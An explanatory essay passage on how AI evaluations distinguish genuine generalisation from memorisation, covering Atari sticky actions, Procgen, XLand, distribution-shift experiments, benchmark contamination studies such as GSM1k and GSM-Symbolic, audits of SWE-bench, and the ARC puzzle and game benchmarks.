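Other ways of adding randomness work less well. Some researchers started each game with a random number of idle frames, but the game is deterministic from then on. If there are at most 30 idle frames, 31 recordings cover every case. Starting from positions reached by human players has the same weakness. Replacing some actions with random ones stops recordings from working, but it can also ruin good play. In Q\*bert, whose hero hops around a pyramid, one wrong action can send him over the edge. With sticky actions, the agent can choose to do nothing before he reaches the edge, which will probably cancel the hop in time.

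Training a program under random disturbances makes it play worse if the game is deterministic. Machado and colleagues cite experiments by Hausknecht and Stone on 61 games, in which a program that had memorised its actions did better than a version trained with disturbances, as long as nothing was random. The second version lost less performance when the games became unpredictable.

### Levels that nobody has played

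An agent that looks at the screen can still memorise the game's layout. It may learn to jump when a particular cloud appears, because a pit always comes next. Sticky actions don't prevent this, because they don't change the layout. Machado and colleagues made limited variation in the games possible by giving agents access to the console's difficulty switches and game modes. Freeway, for example, has eight modes and two difficulty settings.

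A level generator can supply far more variety. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a platform game where the agent must get past enemies and pits to reach a coin at the far end of the level. A program builds each level from a number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same level, and a new seed produces new terrain and obstacles. Researchers can therefore train an agent on a fixed set of levels and test it on others from the same generator, as they would test an image classifier on new pictures.

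Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, giving each agent 256 million steps. Agents with fewer than about 4,000 training levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. The gap shrank as the number of levels grew, but it was still noticeable at 16,000. With 4,000 levels, an agent spends an average of 64,000 steps on each, which gives it plenty of opportunity to memorise them. Agents that received new levels throughout training did best on the test levels. Larger networks also generalised better, as did networks trained with weight decay or randomly altered images.

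The same group extended the experiment to 16 games in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which introduced the Procgen benchmark. Agents memorised small sets of levels in almost all the games, and some games took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In several games, a larger set also improved scores on the training levels, although there was more to memorise. One explanation is that easier levels in a large set help the agent learn skills it needs for the harder ones.

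Another Procgen experiment imitated the Atari platform by always presenting the levels in the same order. The agents made progress through the sequence but learned almost nothing about the game in general. This could not be detected from their training scores, but it became clear when the order was made random.

### Familiar games and unfamiliar opponents

Chollet objected in 2019 that new levels from a known generator test only local generalisation. A developer with the generator can produce as many training levels as necessary, and under that condition Chollet's hashtable could play a game. Doing well on new CoinRun levels would also not show how the agent would cope if the coin became dangerous or gravity reversed.

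The objection limits what the tests can establish, but they are still useful. An agent that fails on new levels from the same generator has not learned even the game it trained on, and many scores published before 2019 could not rule out this failure.

Chollet gives OpenAI Five, a system that plays Dota 2, as an example of how little such skill may generalise. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five trained by playing against itself for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat the world champions in April 2019. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

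The system nevertheless won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 public games, as OpenAI reported in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Both facts can be true because the overall win rate depends on how often each strategy comes up. Suppose a system beats ordinary play 99.9 per cent of the time but wins only one game in ten against a particular trick. If one game in 200 features the trick, the system wins 99.5 per cent overall. Once everyone has copied the trick, it wins 10 per cent. The rules are the same and only the frequencies have shifted. Opponents choose those frequencies, and they have every reason to favour the strategies the system handles worst. Even 45,000 years of practice may contain few examples of a strategy that the system never tries against itself.

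### A wider space of tasks

Another response to Chollet's objection is to vary the game as well as the level. In XLand, a three-dimensional world that DeepMind introduced in 2021, a generator varies the terrain, objects, goals and other players. A later version also varies the rules for what happens when objects touch. Two objects might combine into a third in one task and vanish in another, and the agent may have to discover the rules for itself.

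DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent (AdA) on a vast number of these tasks and described the results in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Each episode gives the agent several attempts at one task. The world resets between attempts, but the agent, a Transformer, keeps its memory of the earlier ones. Training rewards it for doing well over the whole episode, so it can earn more reward overall by using the first attempt to find out how the task works.

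AdA's weights stayed fixed during testing, so any improvement between attempts had to come from its memory. Its scores rose over successive attempts at tasks absent from training, and on a set of hand-designed tasks it adapted about as quickly as human players. It tried out combinations of objects and then used what it had discovered. Larger and more varied sets of training tasks made it adapt better, much as greater task diversity helped networks that learn from examples in their context.

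AdA did more than replay a stored solution, because a hidden rule can make the same action right in one task and wrong in another. But the test tasks still used XLand's physics, objects and types of rule, so Chollet's objection to known generators applies here too. The test did not include tasks that XLand cannot express, such as reading a sign.

### Changing one part at a time

"New environment" can mean many things, and more recent work tries to separate them. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, break one step of play into five factors:

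$$p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s, o)\; p(s' \mid s, a)\; p(r \mid s, a, s')$$

Here *s* is the state of the world, *o* is what the agent observes, *a* is its action, *s'* is the next state and *r* is the reward. At the start of an episode, the first factor is the distribution of starting states. The others describe how the agent perceives the world, how it turns observations into actions, how the world responds and how rewards are assigned. A shift is a change in at least one of the mechanisms that produce these factors. A change in how the agent chooses actions doesn't count as a shift if it comes from ordinary learning, but does if it comes from how a device runs the network, such as rounding numbers more coarsely.

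By this definition, the world can look different from moment to moment without any shift. Obstacles that always move by the same rule are part of a fixed task, and a shift occurs only if that rule changes.

Wibowo and colleagues tested the five changes separately in a 30-by-30 grid, where an agent has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. They used three standard learning methods, DQN, A2C and PPO. After 250 episodes they changed one factor, and the agents kept learning for another 150. The table gives the success rate at the end, averaged over five runs.

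| Change after episode 250 | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate before the change | 96% | 81% | 73% |
| Agent starts on the right side, not at the bottom | 48% | 81% | 62% |
| Obstacles start to move | 91% | 44% | 40% |
| Rewards and penalties change in size | 68% | 61% | 62% |
| Agent's view shifts by one cell in both directions | 61% | 65% | 90% |
| Agent's scores for its actions are rounded | 77% | 78% | 83% |

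DQN coped best with moving obstacles, which hurt PPO most. A test of only that change would have put DQN far above PPO, and a test of only the shifted view would have reversed the ranking. With five runs per condition, many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The experiment is less informative about the immediate effect of each change. Wibowo and colleagues measure success as a moving average over 50 episodes, so a single episode can change it by at most 2 percentage points. The immediate effects they report range from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 0.4, which is about all this measure could have shown.

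They also re-analysed published results from larger simulations, and again the effect depended on the kind of change. In tests of simulated hand movements, a method called PIE-G succeeded about 86 per cent of the time in training. Its success rate fell to 60 per cent after large changes in colour and to 16 per cent after large changes in camera position. Another method, SGQN, fell from about 89 per cent to 32 per cent after the colour changes and to 51 per cent after the camera changes. In results from Robust Gymnasium, a 2025 benchmark, a simulated running robot controlled by PPO scored 5,751 without disturbances. Random noise in its observations cut the score to 901, while noise of the same nominal size in its actions cut it to 3,790.

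Claims that an agent is robust to change therefore need to specify the change. Wibowo and colleagues classified 11 earlier studies of agents under shifting conditions, and none had tested a change in how the agent perceives the world or in how a device runs the agent. They chose the studies as illustrations, so such tests may be more common in the literature as a whole.

Two changes can also cancel out in an agent's first observations. Suppose an agent starts on the left 70 per cent of the time and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30 per cent of the time, but someone has also mirrored the camera. The agent sees "left" 70 per cent of the time in both cases, so it can detect the changes only by moving and observing the results.

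### When the same view calls for different actions

An agent that chooses its action from the current observation alone cannot use what it learns this way, because it has forgotten it by the next step. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that has to do well in several versions of a world without being told which one it is in. Suppose two versions share a place that the agent observes identically in both, but no action there is right in both. They prove that if the agent does nearly as well as possible in both versions, its memory on reaching that place must differ between them.

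The proof starts from the price of a mistake. Let *g* be the least that a wrong action at the shared place costs compared with a right one, and *ρ* the smallest probability that a good agent reaches the place. Rewards lose value by a factor *γ* with every step of delay, and the agent arrives after *t* steps. If it then acts wrongly with probability *w*, it loses at least *ργ^t gw* overall. An agent that falls short of the best possible result by no more than *ε* can therefore be wrong at most a fraction

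$$\eta = \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\, \gamma^t g}$$

of the time. In the first version it must choose that version's right actions with probability at least 1 − *η₁*, and in the second it may choose those same actions with probability at most *η₂*. Its choice depends only on its goal and its memory, and the goal is the same. So the two distributions of memory states must differ by at least

$$1 - \eta_1 - \eta_2$$

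on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. If the agent always reaches the place after ten steps, with *γ* = 0.99, *g* = 0.5 and *ε* = 0.05, each *η* is 0.11 and the difference is at least 0.78. The result holds for any kind of memory, including a network's internal state or a list of recent events.

Yamin and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a small world where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent knows whether its target lies up or down, but in half the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. An agent that chooses one direction and sticks with it succeeds half the time.

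| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| DQN, sees only its position and goal | 19% |
| DQN, also sees its last few positions and actions | 88% |
| Network with a running memory of positions | 75% |
| Network with a running memory of positions and actions | 78% |
| DQN, told whether the controls are swapped | 100% |
| Network with a running memory, also told | 78% |

The agent without memory did worse than if it had always made the same choice. It often wavered at the fork or went back down the corridor until time ran out. Yamin and colleagues blame the training, which rewarded opposite actions for the same view. A classifier has the same problem when its labels change from task to task. The networks with a running memory fell short for a different reason. They evidently had trouble learning the task even when the missing information was available, since one that was told about the controls still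 scored no higher than 78 per cent.

To see what the agents remembered, Yamin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from an agent's internal state whether the controls were swapped. When the agents first reached the fork, the classifier did no better than guessing, because nothing in the corridor depends on the vertical controls. After the agents had tried one arm and come back, it was right 97 to 100 per cent of the time for those with memory and 50 per cent for the one without. The theorem specifies what a successful agent has to remember, but the agent can only get that information by acting.

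A second theorem concerns agents whose memory lets them predict the value of each action for many simple goals, such as being in a particular cell at the next step. An action's value for such a goal is the probability that it leads to that cell, so anyone who can read these values off the memory can also reconstruct how the world responds to each action. In the experiment, a program tried to predict the next position at the fork from an agent's memory. For one of the networks with a running memory, it was wrong 17 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for always predicting the most common position. For the agent without memory, the two error rates were the same.

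The agent could do all this without learning anything that was not in its training. It had practised with both sets of controls, so it could store the right action for each and use its memory only to recognise which set it had. A table with two entries would be enough. If pressing "up" moved the agent up, it would use the usual controls, and otherwise it would reverse them. Such an agent would pass this test but could still fail if "up" began to move it sideways.

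## What a score on a fixed test can show

The success rate in that grid world does not show whether an agent has stored two sets of controls or worked out how controls behave in general. The same is true of any other test that only checks whether answers are right.

The standard test in machine learning is of this kind. Researchers hold back some of their examples, train on the rest and count the errors on the part they held back. For a trained system *f* and a test set *S*, the error is

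$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,y) \in S} \mathbb{1}[f(x) \ne y]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. As Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, explain, researchers use this number as a proxy for the error over the whole distribution that supplied the test. The proxy is sound if the test examples are independent draws from that distribution and played no part in building the system. Only chance then separates the two errors. With 10,000 questions, a 95 per cent confidence interval extends at most about 1 percentage point either way. With 100 questions and a score near 50 per cent, it extends about 10.

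The formula does not depend on how *f* arrives at its answers. Suppose three programs answer sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. There are 10,000 such sums, all equally likely, and the test has 1,000 questions. The first program has a table built from 50,000 random examples, which covers all but 0.7 per cent of the sums. The second adds the numbers but makes a mistake 0.7 per cent of the time. The third has only the leaked answers to the test.

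| Program | The test | New test from the same source | Sums the program has never met | Numbers from 100 to 199 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table from 50,000 examples | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Addition with occasional slips | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Leaked answers | 100% | 9.5% | 0% | 0% |

A new test exposes the leaked answers but not the table, because its questions come from the same 10,000 sums. To distinguish the table from addition, the tester has to choose sums that were missing from training or that use numbers outside the old range. The last column assumes that the adding program makes no more mistakes on larger numbers. If it made more, its score would fall too, even though it was still adding.

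### How much a leak can hide

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Suppose a system has stored the answers to a share *c* of the test and gets a share *a* of unfamiliar questions right. Its score on the old test and its loss on new questions of the same difficulty are

$$\text{score} = c + (1-c)\,a, \qquad \text{loss} = c\,(1-a)$$

If a fifth of a test has leaked, a system that has memorised the leaked answers and gets 70 per cent of new questions right will score 76 per cent on the old test and drop 6 points on a new one. A system that gets 95 per cent of new questions right will drop only 1 point. Comparing old and new scores is therefore a good way to detect leaks in weak systems but not in strong ones, which would get most of the leaked questions right anyway.

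### New questions made to match the old ones

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 (2,000 images) and ImageNet (10,000 images) by repeating the procedure that had produced the originals. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and paid workers to check them under the original instructions. Every model did worse on the new sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent.

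With *S'* for the new test and *D'* for the distribution behind it, the difference between the two errors has three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The drop in score on the new images has three parts. The first arises when researchers keep adjusting their models until the models do well on one particular test. The second is a distribution shift, meaning here that the new images are harder. The third is chance, but with this many images its effect is too small to explain the drop.

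The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new tests, although ten years of adjustment to the old tests should have hurt them most. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues conclude that adjustment to the old tests is unlikely to have caused the drop in scores, though they can't rule out a kind of adjustment that lowers every model's score by about the same amount.

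Recht and colleagues have better evidence for a shift. Each worker saw a grid of photographs and picked those that showed a given object, so every image had a selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it. Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from one pool of correctly labelled photographs. The set that gave the drop matched the selection frequencies of the original images, with an average of 0.73. On a set with an average of 0.85, the drop was 3.2 points, and on a set of the most often picked images, with an average of 0.93, the models did 2.1 points better than on the original test. The choice among correct photographs therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points.

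Even the matching was biased, because selection frequencies are estimates. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) explains how this affects the comparison. Suppose that ten workers see each photograph, and that each worker has a 90 per cent chance of picking a clear one and a 50 per cent chance of picking an unclear one. Either kind could get seven votes. If 80 per cent of the images in the original test are clear, 66 per cent of those with seven votes are clear. In a new pool where only 40 per cent are clear, 25 per cent of the images with seven votes are clear. Images with the same number of votes are therefore harder, on average, in the new set.

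So the drop on ImageNet shows how sensitive the models were to small changes in the choice of images, but it doesn't show that they had memorised the old test. People may be less sensitive to such changes. In a small trial on CIFAR-10, average human accuracy was about the same on the old images as on the new ones that models found hardest.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did the same for GSM8K, the word problems that Chollet and Patel argued about. They paid people to write new problems, without help from a language model, for a set called GSM1k. A second person then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,205 remained after this check, a quality audit and a final selection that matched the size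 of the answers to GSM8K's.

The evidence that the old and new questions are equally hard is stronger here than for ImageNet. People asked to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier.

The largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 points, and nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on GSM1k. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to have a larger gap (Spearman's r² was 0.36), as expected if they had memorised parts of it. But the gaps are small relative to the scores. Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved over half of the new problems. By the formula for leaks, a model that solves half of all new problems would score 6 points higher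 on GSM8K if 12 per cent of that test had leaked.

The leading models of 2024, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, lost little or nothing on the new problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that either the developers filtered the training data more carefully or the models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen the test. They favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. But a model that gets 95 per cent of new problems right would score only 1 point higher on the original test if a fifth of that test had leaked, and a comparison of this size cannot reliably detect that. The result shows that these models can do well without leaked answers, but their training data may still have included some.

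### The same question with other numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) altered existing problems instead of writing new ones. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. This test can only detect memorised answers, which are wrong once the numbers change, because a memorised solution template, which Chollet thought the models were using, still works. In other versions, they added clauses that made the problem longer, or a clause that sounded relevant but should not affect the answer.

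| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models and suggested that language models imitate solution steps from their training data rather than reason. They also pointed out that scores varied among the 50 versions of the test. In their full results, some of the largest drops in score from the original to the altered questions are doubtful. For example, the base and assistant versions of Gemma-7b are listed with scores of 50 and 33 per cent on the original questions but identical scores, to the decimal, on the altered ones. One of the two rows is probably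 a copying error.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argue in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that the variation is to be expected. If a model gets each question right with probability 0.79, chance alone gives its score on 100 questions a standard deviation of 4.1 points, which is more than the 3.0 points observed for Gemma2-9b.

The altered questions could also be harder. One original problem has 62 toys in total, but its template draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it cannot reproduce the original. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models make mistakes in plain addition and used this to estimate how the larger numbers would affect accuracy on this problem. They predicted that Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all three calculations right would fall from 86.6 to 82.1 per cent, a loss of 4.5 points. Its actual loss over all 100 templates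 was 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the predicted loss was under 1 point. The estimate covers a single template, but it shows that a model could set up every problem correctly and still lose several points.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the numbers in the altered questions are larger overall. They retested 20 of the models with a method that allows for some templates being harder than others, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. After they corrected for the size of the numbers, four of those eight changes were no longer significant. When they asked the models for a short program instead of a worked answer, so that an interpreter did the arithmetic, large numbers no longer affected the results. They found no better explanation than patterns learned from training data for only two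 models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B.

A change that isn't significant may still be real. The comparison uses 100 original questions, and at a score of 85 per cent, chance alone can shift the result by 7 points either way, so a true loss of 4 or 5 points would often go undetected. In their own test, which gave significant results for most models, Mirzadeh and colleagues treat the score on the 100 originals as exact. They accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they don't share those assumptions.

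The large drops came from the irrelevant clauses. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's are "a bit smaller than average". Both o1-mini and Llama3-8b subtracted those five. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released these questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. On the full set, scores fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then kept only the 117 problems whose added clauses it judged truly irrelevant. On those, the models lost 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

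Many of the discarded clauses were ambiguous. If a problem adds that three of a player's baskets later counted as two points instead of three, a careful reader might well change the total. But ambiguity does not explain some of the failures in 2024. For example, o1-preview was asked what school supplies cost now and told that prices were 10 per cent lower last year, and it calculated last year's cost.

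The filter may remove the clauses that mislead language models, because it keeps only those that a language model identifies as irrelevant. When a second model did the filtering, it kept 36 per cent of the problems, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-5.5, and there was still no significant drop. With 117 problems, the test could miss a loss of a few points, but not one of 30 points.

### Questions with a date

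A question first published after a model's training cutoff cannot be in its training data. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore collects programming contest problems with their publication dates, so that researchers can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its cutoff. On problems from one contest site, the scores of one family of models from the company DeepSeek fell sharply for those published from September 2023 onwards, which suggests that the training data included earlier problems.

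Later problems may also be harder, which a second model with a later cutoff can help to check. Suppose one model scores 70 per cent on problems from before its cutoff and 55 per cent on those from the year after. A model trained a year later, which could have seen both sets, scores 72 and 62 per cent. The second model's score falls by 10 points even though both sets predate its cutoff. That leaves 5 points of the first model's 15-point fall that may be due to its being unable to recall the later problems. The estimate is rough because older problems have had more time to spread across the internet, so the second model may have memorised more of them.

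Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, and found little difference between their scores on the old problems and the new ones. This supports their claim that the two sets are equally hard, although models of that age solve too few such problems for the test to detect differences in difficulty reliably.

Dating a question after a model's training cutoff guarantees only that its exact text is new. A contest problem from last week may need the same method as one from ten years ago, and a model with a stored solution template can solve both. Once a test set is published, it can also enter the training data of every later model. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but committed to publishing it by June 2025 at the latest.

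### Two audits of software tests

SWE-bench Verified shows how leaks and faulty questions can affect the same score. It consists of 500 tasks from the public history of 12 software projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code as it stood at the time, and has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. The best score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months before February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives leaks and faulty questions as separate reasons for stopping.

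Many of the benchmark's tests are faulty. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have, such as a function name that the description never mentions. In another 18.8 per cent, they checked for features that nobody had asked for. The faults affect about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. If all of these were impossible, a programmer who solved every other task would score about 84 per cent.

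The other reason is exposure in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the original correction or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. This is strong evidence that the models were trained on these tasks, but OpenAI does not report what share of tasks is affected or how many points exposure adds. A model that can recite a correction when pressed may also be able to work it out without relying on memory.

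The two problems are connected, because a faulty test rewards a model for having seen relevant information in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, or 6 per cent of the benchmark, that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description does not ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that the software had gained such a parameter around version 4.1. The model may have learned this from the published release notes, as a human programmer could. This is ordinary knowledge of the software, but it dates from after the point at which the task is set.

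In February, OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its search had found fewer and milder signs of exposure and no complete fix reproduced word for word. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. This second audit examined faulty tasks and reported no new evidence of exposure. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Software agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and a panel of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

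Faults can also raise a score. In 9.4 per cent of the tasks, the fault that engineers named most often was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The best model's score of 80.3 per cent means it solved about 587 tasks, but the engineers considered all but 482 tasks broken, so it must have passed at least 105 tasks they considered broken. Even if it passed all of the roughly 69 tasks whose main fault was that the tests checked too little, it also passed at least 36 whose main fault should usually have made them harder. The model may have guessed the hidden requirements from the surrounding code or known them from training, or the engineers may have been too strict, and the score alone does not show which.

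Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, from a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed".

### When one score predicts another

In spite of all this, scores on an old test can be a good guide to scores on a new one. The image models that Recht and colleagues tested kept almost the same order on the new images. For ImageNet, the relation was

$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

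The fit is closer still if one converts each accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Suppose that the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ²*, and that each classifier has a single level of skill, *s*. Its accuracy is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Harder images raise *μ*, which moves every classifier down by the same distance on this scale. If that distance is half a standard deviation, a classifier with 84.1 per cent drops to 69.1, while one with 97.7 drops only to 93.3. Strong systems can therefore lose fewer points on new questions even when the shift affects all of them equally.

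Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found similarly close relations for many other shifts, including satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. This is good evidence that progress on fixed tests is not mostly memorisation of those tests, because gains from memorisation should shrink on new data.

However, the relation doesn't show how the models work, since systems that work very differently can lie close to the same line. Recht and colleagues included two older methods that do not use deep networks, and both kept exactly the same rank on the new images as on the old.

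The model behind the line assumes that the same cases are hard for all systems. Miller and colleagues found weaker relations for some artificial distortions of images and for tissue samples from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Wibowo and colleagues' comparison of PIE-G and SGQN, two methods for simulated hand movements, also breaks the pattern, because which method does better depends on the kind of change. If every label flips, the relation reverses, and the most accurate classifier becomes the least accurate. A shift outside the support can eliminate the relation, as with the table of sums and the program that adds.

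## Tests built from tasks the system has not met

A tester who wants to tell a rule from a table has to ask questions that the table cannot hold. Chollet ended his 2019 paper with a test built on this principle, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The first grid of a pair is an input and the second is the matching output. The solver has to work out the rule that connects them and apply it to a new input. Here is a made-up puzzle in this format, with digits for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

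```
     Example 1            Example 2               Test
 input     output     input     output     input     output
 2 0 0     0 0 0      1 0 0     0 0 0      0 6 0     ? ? ?
 0 0 0     0 0 0      3 0 0     1 0 0      0 0 0     ? ? ?
 0 0 4     2 0 4      0 0 0     3 0 0      0 8 7     ? ? ?
```

Both examples fit the rule that coloured cells fall until they hit the floor or another cell. Moving every coloured cell to the bottom row would also explain example 1, but not example 2, where two cells share a column and only one can be at the bottom. A rule that moves everything down one row fits example 2, but in example 1 the 2 moves down two rows and the 4 stays put. Under the falling rule, the 6 in the test grid drops one row and lands on the 8, and nothing else moves.

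A lookup table of input grids would not work, because even a grid of nine cells has a billion possible fillings and the right output for a given input also depends on the puzzle. If the examples had shown grids turning into their mirror images, the 7 would belong in the bottom left corner. ARC puzzles are therefore mutually exclusive tasks, and a solver that ignores the examples will fail.

A solver could still store a list of rules and use the examples only to pick one. ARC is meant to prevent this by giving every puzzle its own rule. Chollet told Patel that nobody can memorise the solution programs in advance, so the solver has to put together a new one each time. It builds each program from what he calls core knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object, which any four- or five-year-old has.

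A system can still solve some new puzzles by combining reusable parts. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private test puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. With 100 operations there are 100 million chains of four, and a computer can test each of them against a puzzle's examples.

### A forecast and what followed

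In June 2024, Patel asked Chollet whether the largest language model might reach 80 per cent on ARC within a year. Chollet, who said average people scored about 85 per cent, was "pretty skeptical". If a model did reach 80 per cent, he would want to know how, because training on millions of similar puzzles would still be memorisation, and ARC might turn out to be vulnerable to that.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 passed the mark six months later. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet set up with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, announced the result on 20 December 2024. The preview version of o3 scored 75 per cent at $200 a puzzle and 88 per cent at more than $1,000, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had also scored 75 per cent, at 49 cents a puzzle.

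Chollet's forecast was wrong if o3 counts as a language model. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) distinguishes base models, which answer more or less directly from their weights, from reasoning models, which first work through a long chain of intermediate steps. According to the paper, base models still did poorly on the original ARC in March 2026, and reasoning models were the first to show "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve problems without a ready-made method. Chollet had told Patel that models of the time lacked this ability to adapt during the test, and Patel had replied that people who believed in larger models expected to add it easily. Chollet was right that the ability was missing, but he underestimated how soon models would gain it.

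A harder set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. Its rules have several steps or depend on context, and people need about 300 seconds for a puzzle instead of 30. More than 400 untrained people tested the puzzles to ensure that each was solvable. In December 2025 the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent at $2.20 a puzzle. Seven months later GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent.

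### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so reaction speed doesn't matter. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy enough to teach the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

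The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If people typically finish a level in *h* actions and the system takes *a*, the level contributes

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap slightly above 1. A system that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 per cent. Thinking costs nothing, however long it takes. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third. A system that finished only the first level of every game, as efficiently as people do, would score 6.7 per cent.

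At first, the best models scored well below the human figure of 100 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50 per cent in the paper's April revision. The human figure means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that everyone did. The standard of comparison has also changed, from the second-best of the ten players at launch, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported, to the median player among those who finished the level. If the second-best player needs 10 actions and the median player needs 15, a system that needs 15 scores 44 per cent by the old standard and 100 per cent by the new one.

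The scores rose within months. The table combines the figures above with those in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*, which runs to late November 2026.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 88% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.50% |
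| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | – | – | 0.43% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
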